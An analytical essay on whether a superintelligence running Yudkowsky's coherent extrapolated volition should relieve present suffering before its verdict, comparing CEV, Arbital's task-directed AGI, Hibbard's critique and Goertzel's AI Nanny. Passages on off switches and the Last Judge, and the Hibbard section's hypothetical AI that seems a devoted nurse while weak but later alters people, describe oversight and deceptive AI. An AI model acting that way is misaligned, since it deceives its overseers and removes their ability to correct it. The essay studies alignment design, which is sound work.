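# Relieving present suffering before an AI's value extrapolation finishes

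## What the question asks and what waiting costs

Value extrapolation is a proposal for directing a very powerful artificial intelligence. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for longer, and then act on the answer, rather than follow a list of values written by its builders. No such AI exists. If somebody built one, people would go on falling ill, going hungry and dying while it worked out the answer. The question is what it should do for them in the meantime, given that helping on a large scale might change the answer.

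### Why a procedure instead of a list

The argument for extrapolation begins with the claim that any list of moral principles written for an AI will probably be wrong. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the best-known proposal of this kind, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) complained that people who offered "Four Great Moral Principles" for an AI never added an escape clause in case they had picked the wrong four. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a list of ten commandments leaves out all the others, so a machine ordered to keep people from harm might do it by taking away their liberty. Moral opinion also changes. Yudkowsky pointed out that segregated buses were still within living memory, and that some practice that seems harmless now may look as bad in a few years.

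Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, argues that the builders of a superintelligence have to say which kinds of change in values count as progress. It names learning more facts, considering more arguments and understanding oneself better. The page uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had needed to program a superintelligence, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. Letting the machine's values drift would not have fixed this, since plenty of changes are not improvements. Having the machine predict what people will believe in a thousand years would not help either, because its own presence would affect the prediction, and because people might by then have blissed themselves out while tinkering with their brains.

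There is also a political argument that people who disagree about values might accept a common procedure for settling them, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let experiment settle it. According to Arbital, though, this is easier before the procedure has produced an answer. A later report with the same main title, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010), adds that programming in any one moral theory would immediately run into philosophical difficulties, whereas a system could be built to discover what goals people would want on reflection.

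A machine given a list of values could act on it the day it starts, but a machine given a procedure for extrapolating values has to run the procedure first. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want such a machine to do. Fred would need years of education before he could say. The machine has to work out where those years would lead him, do the same for everybody else, and account for how all these people would influence one another. Some of the delay is deliberate. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down, but never to guess. Arbital describes a variant in which an up-or-down vote, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, decides whether to accept the result. If the result is rejected, a second extrapolation follows.

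Nobody knows how long the extrapolation would take. A fast enough machine might need hours. Advocates of a long reflection, in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, envisage a process lasting centuries or longer. During the wait, a machine that can model eight billion minds could presumably also design vaccines and organise food deliveries.

### The terms, by way of a refrigerator

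Arbital explains extrapolation with an example. Someone asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that, judging that the person would have asked for lemonade if they had known what was there. The friend's reasoning is a small extrapolation procedure, and its output is "bring lemonade." The person who asked is the extrapolation base, meaning the set of beings whose values go into the procedure. In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the base is all living humans, and the AI acts on the extrapolated wishes they share.

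Now suppose the refrigerator is at the far end of a large building and the search takes an hour. A glass of water from the nearest tap would be interim relief, which is help for those who suffer before the verdict is reached. The water may also change the right verdict, since someone who has just drunk a pint of it may no longer want lemonade. That would be a value shift, a change that an intervention causes in what people want or believe is good.

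The friend could go by what the thirsty person wanted at the moment of asking. This is a recorded base, fixed at one date so later changes in people do not alter the input. Or the friend could consult the person as they are by the end of the hour. This is a live base, made up of living people who keep changing while the procedure runs.

An AI authority is an AI with enough power to govern the world and no human institution able to overrule it. The kitchen example has no counterpart to this, because anybody in the house can tell the friend to sit down.

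### What the gap costs

One rough measure of the harm done by waiting is the number of people who die each day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a page that its publisher updates, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. The 2025 figure is a projection, since the United Nations estimates run only to 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024). The next update should come in July 2027. The two daily figures differ by less than two per cent, which is too little to affect the rest of this report.

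At 170,000 deaths a day, about 85,000 people die before a verdict that takes twelve hours. About five million die before one that takes a month, and about 62 million before one that takes a year. Over a century, the same rate would mean 6.2 billion deaths, roughly three quarters of the number of people now alive.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the AI authority could prevent every death from its first hour, which is hard to believe for ageing or for a car crash already under way. Counting only child deaths gives a smaller figure, and preventing most of them needs no new science. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) reports that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024, 2.3 million of them newborns. That is about 13,400 children a day, or 6,700 in a twelve-hour wait. The report says that proven, low-cost care could prevent most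 of these deaths. Help would still take time to arrive, though people already know how to provide clinics and vaccines.

A count of deaths also leaves out most of the suffering. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, about one in ten, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, on less than $3.00 a day adjusted for local prices. Its *Poverty* page gives 811 million for 2026. At that level, a twelve-hour wait amounts to about 1.1 million person-years of extreme poverty. These figures do not include wild animals.

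Whether waiting is acceptable therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. Someone who would accept a twelve-hour delay for the sake of an untainted verdict might not accept a year, in which 730 times as many people would die. An AI authority might not know in advance which of these delays it faced. It could decide each day that one more day was a small loss compared with a verdict that will govern everything afterwards, and let a year pass that way.

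### How relief can prejudge the verdict

Interim relief can bias or limit the outcome of the extrapolation by changing the people whose values are extrapolated, removing options that nobody can restore, or changing who has power over the process.

A mother who no longer expects to bury a child may come to care about different things, and so may a man who expects to live for a thousand years. Such a change need not be a corruption. Hunger and fear distort judgement as well, and a procedure that works out what people would want if they knew more is supposed to correct for all these effects. If it did so perfectly, it would reach the same verdict whether a person was fed or starving, and relief would do no damage. Yudkowsky does not promise this. He holds that some of humanity's possible futures depend on decisions people have not yet made, and that the extrapolation may change as they make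 them. He was also still puzzling over a loop in the design, because the procedure's own output is one of the main forces shaping the future it has to predict.

How serious this is depends on what the AI extrapolates from. Yudkowsky suggests that it might use a complete readout of a person's brain state or an approximate model of the mind. If it took such readings of everyone on its first day, it could cure malaria on the second without changing its input, and the worry about changing the people consulted would largely go away. But the people it cured would keep changing, and they would end up living under a verdict based on who they used to be, which may no longer fit them.

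With a live base the worry applies in full, because every cure or meal reaches someone whose values the AI hasn't finished reading. Yudkowsky expresses something similar in his essay, where he asks the AI to leave options open when humanity's course is unpredictable and to wait for people to decide. But waiting also changes a live base, through births and deaths. Ritchie and Mathieu put births in 2025 at 132 million and deaths at 63 million, in a population of about 8.2 billion. Arbital defines the base as people who are still alive, because this is a simple definition that includes everyone in the current political process. If the AI kept updated the base to match, each year of inaction would remove about one person in 130, including everyone whom relief could have saved. A recorded base would still include people who died after the recording, but it would leave out anyone born after it.

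Losing options is a separate problem that a recorded base does not solve. Yudkowsky holds that the initial procedure should not begin with "one-way steps" already taken. An AI authority could protect people from malaria with nets and drugs, or it could exterminate the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Both might save the same number of lives, but extermination would leave no mosquitoes to protect if the verdict then placed some value on them. This would matter less if the AI could rebuild a species from stored DNA, so what counts as irreversible depends partly on the AI's abilities. Death is also irreversible, at least for now, so the concern about lost options is a reason to avoid inaction as well as haste.

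Power is the least visible of the three. Arbital describes a problem that arises when the builders can inspect the verdict before the AI acts on it. If the Greeks look at the result and find no glorious deaths in it, they will be strongly tempted to override it, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a fault that destroys their world. If those builders also spend a year deciding which regions get medicine first, they acquire allies, dependants and a habit of command, all of which would make an override easier. Yudkowsky says that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and directing relief amounts to a large vote. Part of Arbital's reason for consulting all living people is that they can protest and withdraw their support, but people who rely on the machine for food may be slower to do either. A recording of their earlier values doesn't help if whoever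 controls the machine can discard it.

### The two positions

Those who favor acting at once hold that waiting is itself a decision, and one that does known harm. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The risk on any single day without surgery is small, but it accumulates until it kills. He is discussing when to launch superintelligence, whereas here an AI already holds authority. This makes the decision easier in one respect, because the danger of the launch has passed and the deaths that occur during the wait need only be weighed against the risk that acting early would distort the extrapolation's result.

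Relief does not obviously need a theory of the good life either. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, notes that negative utilitarians prioritize reducing pain partly because pain is more immediate and more universal than living well. Arbital argues more bluntly that even if people's wishes never cohere, one could at least give starving people pizza with a topping they like, and that anyone whose philosophy denies that this helps has misunderstood what helping is. On this view, if the extrapolation condemned feeding hungry children, that would discredit the extrapolation, so nobody needs to wait for its verdict before feeding them.

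The opposing position is that a spoiled verdict may be the one mistake nobody can ever correct, since no human body can overrule the AI authority that acts on it. Yudkowsky wrote of trillions of future lives or more, with at least some of the key decisions resting on the six billion people then alive. The deaths during the gap are terrible, but they stop when the gap ends, whereas a distortion in the verdict could last forever. People's idea of what is plainly relief also depends on when they live. Greeks who told their machine to deal with the obvious evils first might have included dying in bed, because they thought it shameful for men. Laukkonen and colleagues give a modern version of this warning, that a system meant to promote flourishing can carry hidden normative beliefs, push its users toward a narrow set of values and justify this as benevolent. An AI authority would be doing that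 to everybody at once, before anyone had established which values were worth having.

Which position seems stronger depends partly on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. Bostrom adopts this view for his paper and observes that it makes individual deaths salient. The impersonal view also counts possible future lives, which makes risks to humanity's whole future the central concern. But neither view commits its holder to one position. Even somebody who cares only about the living has a reason to want the verdict right, because a person whom the AI authority had cured of ageing might live under a spoiled one for many centuries. And to argue for waiting, somebody who counts every future life still has to show that a year of feeding the hungry would change the verdict.

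## Emergency first aid in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper uses the phrase "emergency first aid" near the end, in answers to readers' questions, but never defines it. The paper contains no plan for helping people while the extrapolation runs. The help allowed as first aid would depend on how the procedure weighs people's wishes, because first aid is subject to the same weighing as everything else.

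### How a wish gains and loses weight

Yudkowsky judges an extrapolated wish by its spread, muddle and distance, three concepts that he expected to replace. Spread is unpredictability. For example, a person might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on facts that the AI doesn't know or can't compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana after getting one and complain indignantly after not getting one. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. At short distance, they agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education before finding the answer obvious. At long distance, the wish is incomprehensible to them.

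Yudkowsky's example of medium distance is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. If Fred became that person, he would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves it out of his volition. A feverish man asking for medicine is a much easier case, because he would almost certainly still want the medicine on reflection.

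Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and no strong disagreement counters them. It rises as more people actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, though confused opposition lowers it less. A wish carries more weight if it is strongly felt or comes from a settled philosophy. Coherence therefore differs from a majority vote, and Yudkowsky allows that a minor, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent.

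Yudkowsky gives no formula, but invented numbers show how such a result could come about. If each member of the majority has a strength of 1, halved for muddle, and each member of the minority has a strength of 4, the majority scores 30 and the minority 40. If the minority's strength is 2 instead, it loses by 30 to 20. The result therefore depends heavily on a scale for comparing how strongly different people want things, which the paper does not provide.

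### Slow to act, quick to stop

Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it, and that the procedure should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He reasons that the AI can rule out a thin slice of possible futures on modest agreement, because nearly everything else stays open, but needs much more agreement to steer humanity into a thin slice, because that rules out nearly everything else. As distance and spread increase, the case for acting also weakens faster than the case for refraining.

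To illustrate this, Yudkowsky supposes an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, though it may be a poor reason to fill their lives with cheesecake today.

The same rule can be applied to relief, starting with a positive act. Suppose the AI proposes to give every child with cholera a cheap solution of sugar and salts, which prevents death by dehydration. Parents already ask for this, so the distance is close to zero. There is little spread, since it is hard to imagine most parents learning anything that would make them prefer to let their children die. Any opposition would probably rest on mistakes about what the solution contains, and the extrapolation corrects mistakes of fact. The proposal therefore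 passes even under a procedure that is slow to act.

Suppose the AI proposes to add a drug that dulls grief to the drinking water. Seventy per cent of people, extrapolated a few years ahead, would mildly welcome it. But a sizeable minority, extrapolated much further, would be appalled for reasons they could not explain to anyone now living. The AI would give little weight to a request for action from such distant selves, but their objection to an action keeps most of its weight, so the AI does not add the drug. A real drawback of this rule is that the bereaved go on grieving.

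### What the first-aid passages cover

One reader, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity should accept a solution from outside instead of improving itself. Yudkowsky answered that he pictured the AI's rule as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He says many people had also asked what would happen if the AI could predict people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people themselves. He conceded that avoiding this might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals. But it might predict a whole population much more reliably than any one member, and "perhaps that would suffice for emergency first aid." For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99 per cent confidence that a perfect one would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposition. He guessed that the more obvious a need is, the more likely people's medium-distance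 wishes are to converge on meeting it.

An AI that could extrapolate individuals without error would not have to read eight billion minds to learn broad facts, such as that people want their children to live. It could use a sample, as an opinion poll does. The sample size needed is n = z²p(1−p)/e², where z depends on the confidence level, p is the share of people who agree and e is the margin of error. For 99 per cent confidence (z = 2.576), p = 0.8 and e = 0.02, n is about 2,650 people. Asking a hundred questions, with 99 per cent confidence that every answer falls within its margin, takes only about 6,050.

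A pollster's error comes mostly from who is in the sample, whereas the AI's would come mostly from misjudging each person, perhaps always in the same direction. Yudkowsky worried that avoiding sentient simulations might introduce this kind of systematic bias, which a larger sample would not remove. Coherence may also be poor even if 80 per cent of people mildly favour a measure, because the other 20 per cent may passionately oppose it.

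Finally, Yudkowsky considered how detailed the extrapolation needs to be. He guessed that humanity would want the AI to satisfice, meaning to accept a good enough solution instead of looking for the best one, and to apply first aid "but not do humanity's work on our behalf". If people want only a limited set of emergency measures from the AI, he wrote, the extrapolation need not be very detailed. Even present-day people, guessing from crude models and very little information, might correctly predict some of it.

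Emergency first aid would still require some extrapolation, because the AI has to work out what people would want. Yudkowsky does not say when it would act on the answer. If a coarse extrapolation is enough for first aid, the AI could first answer the few questions on which nearly every plausible version of humanity would agree, and act on those answers while the rest of the extrapolation continued. At 170,000 deaths a day, getting these early answers after one day instead of thirty would save at most about 4.9 million lives.

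It is less clear whether he meant deaths of this kind. The patient in his metaphor is "human civilization", and the passages on first aid do not mention malaria or famine. Atkins's question began with removing humanity's ability to destroy itself, and both may have been thinking mainly of that emergency. But Yudkowsky gave ageing and death as his example of a background rule of human life that is the opposite of what he would prefer. It seems fair to read the phrase as including disease and hunger, though this is an inference.

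### Large cures and disputed emergencies

Whether the caution about acting would block a large cure depends on how the AI describes the cure. Yudkowsky includes preventing things from happening among the interventions that need less agreement. One child's death from cholera next Tuesday occurs in only a thin slice of the possible futures, so preventing it leaves the rest almost untouched. But a planet with no infectious disease is also a thin slice, because nearly all the futures that humanity could reach on its own contain some. The same cure therefore looks like prevention if the AI considers each child separately, but like steering toward a thin slice if it considers the whole planet. The paper does not settle which description applies.

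This probably matters little for cholera, where agreement would be high on either count. It matters more for a cure whose side effects would change how people live. Ending ageing would change marriage, inheritance and work, and the spread in people's wishes about those changes could be enormous even if hardly anyone wanted to die. An AI following these rules might treat a seventy-year-old man's heart disease but withhold a treatment that would make him thirty again.

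Giving weight to strong minorities could also let a hostile minority extort everyone else. Arbital suggests handling strong minorities with Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates spend limited influence on whatever they care about most. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that an objection from Thomas Cederborg was more than enough reason to reject the starting point for that bargaining, in which each delegate has a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The others then face an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than nothing. They would concede almost anything to avoid the draw, so the 1 per cent could set the terms for allowing relief or anything else.

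The AI, rather than any living person, directly decides what counts as an emergency, inferring it from its model of what people would want. But in practice the programmer chooses how confident the model must be, how much agreement is enough and how far ahead to look. For example, if 80 per cent of extrapolated humanity supports a measure, it counts as first aid under a 75 per cent threshold but must wait under a 90 per cent threshold.

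Newborns are a hard case because they have few wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky noticed that infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, if extrapolated individually, might lack the moral and social complexity to want rescue as most people would define it. He therefore gave the decision to humanity collectively. A newborn with an infection gets treatment because nearly everyone else wants the child treated. Christian Rovner, one of his correspondents, was uneasy about a majority having such power over individuals. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure can later give power to individuals, while a system built around individual wishes could never become a collective one.

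Yudkowsky discusses having one person, a Last Judge chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, look at the extrapolated outcome and return a single bit, 1 or 0. The Judge could stop the AI but could not amend its plans: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The job would be unpleasant, he argued, because something in a good future is bound to horrify people now, much as an American of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. A later Arbital page describes the volunteer sitting in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nothing else the Judge has seen can reach the programmers.

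The timing of relief would make the Judge's decision harder. If the AI does nothing until the Judge approves, the Judge knows that every day of hesitation, and every 0, leaves the sick untreated. If the AI has already begun, a 0 shuts it down while it is keeping millions of people alive. A separate check on the first-aid measures could solve this, since a person can inspect a short list of them far more easily than an entire future. Yudkowsky did not discuss this. He was unsure whether the finished theory would require a Judge at all, and thought the problem needed its own essay.

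### If nothing coheres

The procedure might also return no answer. Yudkowsky says that "There is nothing which humanity can be said to 'want' in this sense" is a possible result, and that the AI must not force a better one. He would let it try extrapolating to a different distance or evaluating things in a different order, but only within a small range of options, after which it should fail. He says explicitly that enough spread in the extrapolation would rule out speaking of what humanity wanted, even for emergency first aid. A machine capable of ending hunger would then shut itself down without doing so.

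Yudkowsky had reasons to think that people's extrapolated wishes would probably cohere. Many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, and would disappear if people knew more and thought faster. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, who wish everybody well, add up. Coherence could also fail only in part. In a later remark, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" specifies which parts of an extrapolation the AI should act on. Where people's wishes could settle in several different places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them.

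Arbital is less willing to accept total failure as an answer. If an algorithm found no coherent sense in which people want to avoid being killed, that would suggest its designers had interpreted "wanting" in a silly way. The page treats feeding the starving as help that doesn't require perfect agreement, and it makes a similar point about confused individuals. Someone might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but a helper could still offer all three and see which one the person takes, or let them choose the toppings and just make sure the pizza isn't poisoned. Much interim relief is like checking for poison, since a helper can supply clean water, for example, without deciding what people should do with the rest of their day.

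### Why the design has no rule to help the sick

Yudkowsky rejected building rules about what the world should be like into an AI's starting design, which would exclude even an uncontroversial requirement to treat the sick. He separated the starting design, which is meant to find out what humanity wants, from what he called a Nice Place to Live, a world in which people might enjoy living. Rules for such a world do not belong in the starting design, because they add complexity, they are guesses, and a competent procedure should be able to work them out for itself. A rule built into the structure also tends to be harder to remove later than it would have been to add. For example, a standing order to prevent deaths might remain in force even if the extrapolation concluded that people should have more say over their own deaths.

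Yudkowsky expected whatever replaced the starting design to include a bill of rights, but he thought that if he wrote down ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. He also advised humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superintelligence arrives. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest contact without consent, but became less sure because doing so would eliminate a great deal of human nature, and he did not think all of that was bad. The advice to go slowly fits poorly with first aid, which is urgent. It fits better with what comes afterwards, when the AI has dealt with the emergency and could go on to remake people.

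This argument also applied to the paper's own rules. Partway through, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay had become obsolete in only two days, because he had been confusing the starting design with the Nice Place to Live. He now placed the rules about coherence and influence, including the caution about acting, under the Nice Place to Live. They might still appear in the starting design, but only if they did not make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He left the passage in to show that he was still working things out, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

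This weakens the case for treating first aid as a feature of CEV. The satisficing is a guess about what humanity would choose, and the lopsided treatment of "yes" and "no" is provisional. That leaves only the instructions to ask what humanity wants, never to force an answer, and to fail safely. Yudkowsky's position was much the same four years later. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it, but then said that he was barred from programming any such thing into the AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a procedure for consulting everybody is still one person's preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war.

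Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, make nearly the opposite complaint. They argue that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so that even honesty depends on what idealised people would want. They propose a floor of factual accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. In one example relevant to relief, an AI could get more patients to take a treatment by exaggerating how well it works. Under CEV the AI would lie if idealised humanity approved, whereas their floor would forbid it. Yudkowsky's reasons for keeping rights out of the starting design also apply to this floor, at least to honesty and lawfulness. Accuracy and competence are different because an extrapolation can't run without them.

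In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that humanity needed first aid, but that an AI would harm people if it argued with them or even displayed its reasoning. He expected people who habitually consulted their extrapolated selves to stop inventing philosophies of their own. Eventually they would ask a question and hear that asking their extrapolated selves was the only way they knew to answer questions. He wanted an AI that would "shut up and help." This amounts to an early worry about value shift, caused by the AI's explanations rather than its aid. However, people who receive help without reasons cannot easily tell whether the helper has made a mistake. Yudkowsky did want the world's new rules to be few and simple enough for anyone to learn, so people would know what the AI does for them, though not how it decided to do it.

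### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed building AI that values human happiness directly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he argued that CEV would probably fail to converge, because any prediction of the future is a range of possible futures and a single collective wish might not hold across all of them. This objection is stronger against CEV's full verdict than against first aid. Yudkowsky had already said that the AI would look for measures acceptable across such a range, and treating cholera is likely to be acceptable in almost every future where people still exist.

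Hibbard's political objection is harder to answer. A system that shuts down because humanity's wishes are too chaotic does nothing to stop someone less scrupulous from building another. He also expected the United States government to take over any small group that got close to building such a system. By his account, the government had threatened George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. If the government took over, it would decide who received relief, whatever procedure the programmers had designed.

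Hibbard saw a resemblance between the two proposals because both gave extra weight to the negative. But he wanted unhappiness to count for more than happiness, which pushes an AI to help the worst-off, such as people who are ill, at once, while Yudkowsky wanted objections to count for more than requests, which can delay that help. Hibbard also preferred continuing interaction between the AI and humanity to a "final" volition computed in advance. He overstated this contrast, because Yudkowsky called CEV a starting point and doubted that humankind would use it forever. The difference still affects how long people wait for help, because an AI that learns from their reactions as it goes has no reason to postpone helping them.

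It does have a reason to change them. Yudkowsky's published exchange with Hibbard the following year was about the happiness proposal, not the critique. Yudkowsky had suggested in a draft book chapter that an AI built on that proposal might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces, and Hibbard had objected that a picture would hardly fool such a machine. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky answered that a young AI lacks the power to do this, so nobody would get the chance to train the behavior out. While the AI was weak, it might look like a devoted nurse. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) partly conceded, writing that his original proposal could lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. In his new design, models of present-day people judge the possible futures, so the models serve as a recorded base. The design also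 has a waiting period, during which the central agent only watches people, for as long as its designers choose, before a second agent begins to act.

### A limited AI first

The later Arbital pages postpone CEV. They call it far too difficult for anybody's first advanced AI and recommend it as a target for the second. The first, they say, should carry out limited orders from humans. Its most important job would be some relatively simple act that removes the immediate danger of destruction by AI, after which humanity could take its time over CEV. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, noted that his institute had recently become more interested in supporting technical work on task-based systems.

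Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a limited order as one the AI can finish with bounded effort, in a bounded region of space and time, with nothing to gain by going further. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work, and its builders can limit its abilities to what the task requires. The page's example is curing cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects. Describing that to a machine would be difficult, but perhaps less difficult than describing everything that people value. According to the page, the change might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

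This relief would come before any extrapolation. It would not require even a coarse forecast of what humanity would want on reflection, because a person has asked for the cure. But the aid would still reach people before a later AI extrapolated their values. Under Arbital's proposal, that AI would consult the people alive at the time, so any change in their values caused by the cure would affect the result.

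The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a limited AI is much safer. In a discussion below the Arbital page, he compared an AI that asks its users for instructions with one that usually predicts what they would say and asks only occasionally. The second seemed to him nearly as safe and far more practical, since constant human involvement would soon become unmanageable. He added that an AI that can't predict what its users would regard as harm can't reliably avoid harming them. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI might make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think, on reflection, about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He put the chance that a fully autonomous AI is much harder to build at more than 50 per cent.

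Relieving suffering is a harder task to give an AI than making a burrito. Someone can ask for one cure and check the result, but a programme to end disease involves thousands of decisions about which illness and which region come first, and Christiano's point about human involvement applies to each one. The users would make those decisions. As long as they can overrule the machine, it isn't an authority, though the users themselves might become something close to one. Arbital describes this as the obvious disadvantage of an AI that takes orders. The makers of an autonomous AI face temptation mainly while they are building it, whereas the users of an AI that takes orders face it for as long as they have the machine.

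## Goertzel's AI Nanny, a caretaker ordered to end disease and scarcity

Yudkowsky deliberately left any order to treat the sick out of his starting design, but Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran two computer science firms, included one in his. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he called Yudkowsky's plan for working out humanity's combined values extremely speculative. He proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, which he thought engineers could build in a couple of decades. It would look after the world for up to 200 years and then hand it over. Goertzel expected a Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence, to come next, and humanity would use the intervening time to decide what kind it wanted. The journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), presents the machine as protection against the destructive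 potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

### Seven built-in goals

Goertzel imagined the Nanny as about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would draw on worldwide surveillance and control a huge force of robots, with connections to factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its programmers would give it seven goals:

- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
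- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- an order to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- an order to help abolish human disease, involuntary human death and the practical scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers
- an order to prevent any technology that would threaten its other goals
- a strong inhibition against acts whose results a strong majority of people would oppose, if they knew of them beforehand
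- an order to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals

Goertzel doesn't rank these goals or say how large a strong majority must be. He called the list simplified and idealised, so it would be unfair to read it like a statute. Still, a machine with explicit goals has to interpret them, and most of the difficulties below come from these gaps.

Goertzel's argument for building the Nanny barely involves the order to relieve suffering. It rests on five premises, none of which is about malaria or hunger: nobody can halt technology, small groups can do more and more damage with it, people are losing the ability to monitor it, a Nanny would be easier to build than a reliably good Singularity, and a permanent ban on new technology is undesirable. Four years later, in *Superintelligence* (2015), he judged that writers on the existential risk of AI often exaggerated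 it by presenting possible catastrophes as likely. If so, the protective case for a Nanny is weaker, and the order to relieve suffering needs a separate argument.

Goertzel came close to giving a reason for the relief order when he answered a complaint about the timetable. The complaint was that if researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, everyone would still have to wait another 180. Goertzel replied that if the Nanny is working well, people won't die in the interim and will be having a pretty good time. Without relief, about 11 billion people would die in 180 years at today's death rate. Few people would accept such a long delay from a caretaker that did nothing, so the relief order makes the delay tolerable.

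First aid under CEV has to wait for at least a rough estimate of what people would want on reflection. The Nanny could start immediately, because its majority test only requires predicting what people would think of a plan if they heard about it. GreaterWrong's short wiki entry *Nanny AI* describes this as a reluctance to act against humanity's extrapolated desires. That overstates Goertzel's test, which adds one fact to what people know and leaves their other beliefs alone. Suppose most people wrongly believed that a vaccine caused infertility. An extrapolation would correct that belief before predicting whether they would support a vaccination campaign. Goertzel's test would leave the belief in place, so most people would oppose the campaign, and the Nanny would have a strong reason to hold back.

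### What the order to end involuntary death permits

A woman with pneumonia wants antibiotics, and the Nanny supplies them. A man of ninety with cancer refuses another round of chemotherapy, and the word "involuntary" in the Nanny's order seems to permit it to let him die. But he may be refusing because he is depressed, or because nobody has told him about a gentler drug. The Nanny then has to work out what he would want if he were well and better informed, which means extrapolating his values. Goertzel's design avoids extrapolating humanity's values, but the Nanny can't apply this order without extrapolating the values of some individuals.

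Accidents are a harder case. A climber who falls off a cliff did not want to die, so the order covers the fall. The Nanny could station a rescue robot below the cliff, but closing the mountain would be more reliable. The majority test might not prevent the closure, since most people don't climb and wouldn't much mind, though they would mind losing their cars. The test therefore protects common risky activities better than rare ones. It also counts only how many people object, so unlike CEV it gives the climbers no extra weight for caring more.

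The order also covers death from old age, but the Nanny's other goals could prevent it from finding a cure. If a cure required a much more intelligent machine, the Nanny's inhibition against rapid self-improvement would discourage it from making itself that intelligent. The order against threatening technologies would probably lead it to stop anyone else from building such a machine. People would then keep dying of old age because of restrictions meant to keep the Nanny safe. Goertzel acknowledged that the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent, and regarded this as a temporary drawback.

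If the Nanny did find a cure, it would have many more people to house and feed. With births at their 2025 level and no deaths, the population would reach about 35 billion in 200 years. Restricting births would ease the problem, but a strong majority might well oppose that.

### When a fixed order is wrong

Designers can give an AI Nanny an order that their successors regret. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If somebody had launched a Nanny in 1960 with orders to help abolish disease, it might have tried to "cure" gay people, and it is doubtful that a strong majority would have objected.

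Goertzel's safeguard is to order the Nanny to keep an open mind about whether it has misread its instructions. This would not help if the Nanny understood "disease" exactly as doctors did in 1960, because it would not be misreading anything. Goertzel conceded that the problem has no perfect solution, and that the Nanny might also misinterpret the order to be open-minded. His entire reply to the worry that somebody might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo it, was "Oops." He held that the project didn't have to be safe, only better than the alternatives.

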